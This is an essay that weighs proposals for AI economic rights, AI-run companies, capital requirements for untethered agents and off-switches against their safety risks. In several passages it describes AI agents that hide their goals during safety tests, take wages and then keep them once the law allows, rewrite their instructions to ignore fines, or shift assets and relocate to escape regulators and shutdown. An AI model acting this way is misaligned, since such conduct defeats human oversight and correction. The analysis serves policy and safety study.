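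The safety argument for AI economic rights supports a different law from the one most beneficiaries would want. That law would have to let an AI system keep its earnings and trade with anyone, even if the company that made it objects. A liability shield for a human sponsor would not give the system anything of its own to lose. The argument also applies only to systems that could seriously threaten people, so the sponsor of an ordinary trading bot can't honestly use it to ask for a bank account for the bot.

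### Property that AI owners would defend

Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that human labour will keep its value. Assadi points out that the other 49 US states are strong enough to amend the Constitution and take everything in Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of wealth not owned by the federal government. Assadi argues that they refrain mainly because people elsewhere would fear being next and would stop working and investing.

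If some AI systems seized what humans owned, other AI systems that owned property would fear that theirs could be taken next. Even a system that wanted only paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them, because a revolt could fail.

The history of England and Ireland gives some reason to doubt this. Henry VIII took the monasteries' land, but lay landowners kept investing in theirs. Irish Protestants barred Catholics from buying land for most of a century while their own titles stayed secure. People may tolerate expropriation when a clear boundary separates the victims from everyone else, and the boundary between humans and AI systems would be very clear.

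Assadi thinks that denying AI systems rights would sharpen the boundary between them and people, much as slavery gave rebels a reason to treat all free people as enemies. If different kinds of AI system joined the economy gradually and worked in organisations with people, there might be no obvious human side to attack. A single system that suddenly overtook everyone wouldn't need other owners' confidence, so it would lack that reason for restraint. Assadi gives a rapid, software-driven leap of this kind a 5–10% chance, but the data behind the estimate are very noisy.

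### Who would still be paid

An AI system with property rights could also demand wages. Assadi argues that a company would then recover the cost of training a system only if the system chose to pay it back, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to create systems that shared their aims.

Beneficiaries' income after repeal would therefore depend partly on the AI system's goals. In the earlier example of an agent with $100 million, the token holders needed about 27% of its income after repeal to do as well as before. A developer could train an agent to be generous towards its maker. Most nominees and sponsors, and token holders who bought in later, could not train the agent themselves, so they would have to rely on contracts or on the developer training it to pay them too.

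Even the developer might not be paid, because an agent could appear willing to pay during training and then keep the money once the law let it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* cites experiments in which AI models hid their goals during safety tests, so a company couldn't treat good behaviour in training as proof that the payments would continue.

The two parts of Assadi's case are also in tension. An agent that gives nearly all its wages to its maker accumulates little property, so it has little to lose in a revolt. That may not matter if the agent shares its maker's aims and so has no wish to revolt, but then its training is keeping people safe, and the property right adds much less.

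### Making agents put up money

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (August 2026), Pearson and the economist Tyler Cowen start from a narrower problem. An agent is "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or organisation, perhaps because its creator has died or lives in North Korea. They ask whether requiring such agents to hold money would make them more careful, as capital requirements do with banks. They offer the idea "as an exploratory test, not as a recommendation".

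The requirement could work only if an agent had a lasting identity, cared about losing money and kept its money where a court could take it. None of these is certain. An agent might abandon its registered identity after causing harm, or rewrite its instructions so that fines no longer influenced it. Cowen and Pearson would make registration a condition of buying computing power, which every agent needs. But an agent would need money to register, so it would first have to earn some outside the system or borrow it.

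They also admit that an agent could avoid the requirement by paying a nominee to open an account, so repeal might not put nominees out of business. Suppose registration required an agent to set aside $1 million that could otherwise earn 10% a year. The agent would lose $100,000 a year in income, while a nominee who charged $200 a month would cost $2,400 a year. Agents that wanted to avoid the rule would keep hiring nominees, who might then support repeal as long as it came with expensive conditions.

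Cowen and Pearson conclude that capital could make a mostly well-behaved agent more cautious but probably wouldn't deter a malicious one. They worry more about a large population of agents, in which those that cared most about money would probably end up with the most of it, and others might have to copy their methods to compete. Agents could also treat a fine as a price and break the rule whenever doing so was worth more than the fine. If they are right, a law meant to restrain untethered agents might give the most power to those that people should trust least.

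### Human owners in a state that may not need them

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Salib, Goldstein and the law professor Yonathan Arbel also propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AI systems would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and sue, but the law would recognise its actions only if they carried a secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers, such as letting another AI system spend $500 on computing but not borrow money.

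The certificate would show which human was behind a transaction. Identifying the right AI system to penalise is harder, because systems can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a pair of twins. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crime deters nobody. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame while Betty carries on.

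An A-corp is supposed to solve this by pooling the money and computing power its managers need. The managers would share control only with systems that had the same goals, since others might waste the resources or get the company sued. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. The survivors should behave like single agents with something to lose, even if none of the AI systems inside them cared about the law.

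Human ownership makes the A-corp attractive to beneficiaries, but it may weaken the managers' incentive to obey the law. The managers have less to protect if an owner can withdraw all the profit as soon as it appears. Limiting withdrawals would strengthen the incentive, but the owner would get less. A lobby of sponsors would presumably ask for easy withdrawals. It might also want the A-corp to be optional, whereas Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption would not be enough.

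They recognise gradual disempowerment as an objection they have to answer. The main protection in their design is that every A-corp has an identifiable human owner, even if an AI system runs the business for decades.

Human ownership of A-corps only partly answers *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, which is as much about governments as about companies. States have traditionally needed their citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which gave citizens some power over them. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies, and used AI systems as officials and soldiers, would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Human owners would still receive the profits, but there might be very few of them. If 10,000 people owned nearly all the A-corps, a government could look after those owners and neglect everyone else.

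Britain's need for Catholic soldiers in 1778 supports the view that people gain rights partly because governments need them. Alaska is a counterexample, since its oil money did not stop voters from defending their dividend. But American courts and regular elections also protected Alaskans, and a government that no longer needed its people might find it easier to weaken both.

None of this requires AI economic rights, because companies could replace workers and taxpayers with AI systems that remained their property. But the rights would remove the last human claim on some of the income, since an AI system that owned itself would have no shareholders to pay. They would also reduce the power of the AI companies that now collect that income. Someone who fears a small group of owners more than independent AI systems could therefore accept much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument and still favour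 the rights.

### What would carry each step

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, reject that trade because they think almost any rights for AI would be a slippery slope towards human disempowerment. Aguirre is the president of the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy organisation that published Brakel's article, and he and Hoel openly argue for one side. Slippery-slope arguments are easy to make about any reform, so this one depends on whether something would push lawmakers from each step to the next.

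The easiest step toward AI economic rights is to let an AI system run a company, which requires no new grant of rights. Companies have acquired many of the legal powers of people over several centuries, and an AI system running one, as it would under Delaware's proposal, could use those powers in practice. *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of a company's right to spend money on elections. If the AI manager controls the budget, it could fund a super PAC without any legislature deciding that AI systems should take part in politics. If the company had a human owner who was paying attention, the owner could stop it.

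Moving from a company's rights to rights held by the AI system itself is much harder. Hoel and Aguirre themselves describe how Pope Innocent IV, in about 1250, treated a monastery as a kind of person but gave it different rights from a human being's. Companies still can't vote nearly eight centuries later, so a legal fiction can evidently last a very long time without becoming full personhood.

Hoel answers that AI systems are easier than companies to mistake for people and can argue for themselves. A monastery could send its abbot to Parliament, but it didn't attract the sympathy that millions of users might feel for a chatbot that asked them for help. Ehrett adds that law develops by analogy, so a judge who had already accepted AI systems as company managers might find it easier to justify extending their legal status further.

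The beneficiaries would probably resist giving AI systems rights of their own, because the systems could then keep the profits. Those who had pushed hardest for the earlier step would have the most money to lose. Their opposition might not be decisive, but it makes the earlier step less likely to lead to this one than Hoel and Aguirre suggest.

Fear of a slippery slope can also block a reform before anyone learns whether further changes would have followed. According to *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future* (2025), many people opposed legal personhood for two chimpanzees, and later for an elephant called Happy, because of what it might lead to. New York's highest court declined to hear the chimpanzees' case and ruled against Happy, so we can't learn from either case whether other animals would have been next.

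Voting rights are the most extreme step. Hoel points out that AI systems could copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters, and an agent with 200 million copies would have more votes than all the Americans who voted in 2024. But this danger is so obvious that almost every politician would have a reason to refuse. The right to own a warehouse or enforce a loan does not naturally lead to a right to vote, and no one seems likely to profit enough from AI voting to campaign for it.

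A more plausible version of the slope ends in wealth that governments can't easily reach. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes a scenario from Hoel and Aguirre in which thousands of AI-run companies are registered in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators sued one, the group would move that company's assets to sister companies, create new ones and file court challenges all at once. A company with no human in charge might also break a rule whenever it expected to profit, because it would have no human managers who risked prison. If breaking the rule earned $5 million and carried a 20% chance of a $10 million fine, the expected fine would be only $2 million.

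Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, are less worried about losing control. They argue that American law would let governments require an off-switch even for an AI system with the rights of a natural person. Officials could suspend a dangerous system and store it to restart later, which would interfere with its rights much less than deleting it. The legal question is simpler still for an AI-run company because, as they note, a state may dissolve any corporation it has created.

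They are probably right about the law, but a legal power is useful only if a government is willing and able to use it. When New Jersey changed the terms on which it chartered companies in 1913, businesses responded by incorporating in Delaware. An AI-run company might move within minutes. Its sponsors, lenders and customers might also lobby against a shutdown that would cost them money, long before anyone claimed that the AI system had rights.

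### Requiring a human in control

Hoel and Aguirre want every company that operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable person who really controls it and answers for what it does. International money-laundering standards could deny bank access to companies without such a person. Hoel and Aguirre also propose a national registry that would tie each AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read.

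They say they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human, which is a serious problem for their proposal. Suppose an AI-run company earns $1 million a year and pays a retired man $20,000 to sign its forms. Prosecutors would have someone to charge, but the company would behave no differently unless he understood its business and could stop the company. If prison became a real possibility, he would ask for more money, and the company might look for someone poorer or more desperate.

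These paid signatories would be nominees, like the human directors who could get around Ohio's bill. They would probably oppose any check on whether they really made decisions, which might keep the rule in force for a long time but remove most of its value. Limiting how many companies one person could supervise would help.

Some protection is possible without settling who controls what. Markovic describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm on its own. The law doesn't change the AI system's status, but it makes it harder for a sponsor to use the system's independence as an excuse. Supporters of AI economic rights could also support this rule, unless they want those rights in order to escape liability.

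### Moral advocacy with no beneficiary

Some critics think financial interests drive the idea of AI rights. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) blames technology executives and venture capitalists for trying to extend personhood to robots. In *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, Pasquale (2024) compares robot rights with corporate rights and argues that corporate rights have mostly increased the power of capital over workers, consumers and voters.

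AI companies' behaviour in court gives this view some support. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) reports that when the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company argued that their claims would restrict protected speech. But OpenAI, like Character.AI, wanted this protection for itself and did not ask for its chatbot to own anything.

People can also support AI rights without standing to profit. *Artificial Persons* (2026) makes a philosophical case based on John Rawls's two moral powers: the ability to understand and act on a sense of justice, and the ability to form and revise a view of what makes life worthwhile. It argues that these powers matter to personhood about as much as the capacity to feel does. It recommends more research into whether AI systems have them, which would not make money for token holders.

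The difference between moral and financial demands becomes clear when an AI system's interests conflict with its owner's. A person who thought an AI system could suffer might want it to be able to refuse work. Its sponsor would almost certainly oppose that, because the sponsor is paid from the system's earnings. Both might support giving the system a right to enforce contracts, but the moral advocate would care how much of the money the system kept, while the sponsor would want it to keep as little as possible.

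The two campaigns could still merge. *AI Rights for Human Safety* advises people who care mainly about AI suffering to argue for contract and property rights, partly because a safety argument can win political support more easily. Sponsors would welcome respectable allies who asked for contract rights now and left AIs' right to refuse work for later. Legislators might then hear the same request from both groups without being able to tell how much of the pressure came from money.

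This makes the argument about beneficiaries harder to test. If a legislature granted AI systems economic rights after a long campaign by philosophers and chatbot users, the old restriction would not have caused its own repeal, even if some sponsors later became rich. The chimpanzee cases show that lawyers will pursue rights for a non-human for years without anyone expecting a share of its earnings. A record of who paid for a campaign, and what they asked for when their interests differed from the AI system's, would be much better evidence than the law's passage.

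Hoel and Aguirre hope to weaken the moral case by having companies build "qualiaphobic" AI systems, which have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This might satisfy people whose main concern is suffering, but not someone who accepted the reasoning in *Artificial Persons*, because a system might reason about justice and revise its own aims without feeling anything. To also avoid a moral claim based on those abilities, a company would have to leave out some of the abilities that make an agent worth trusting with a business.
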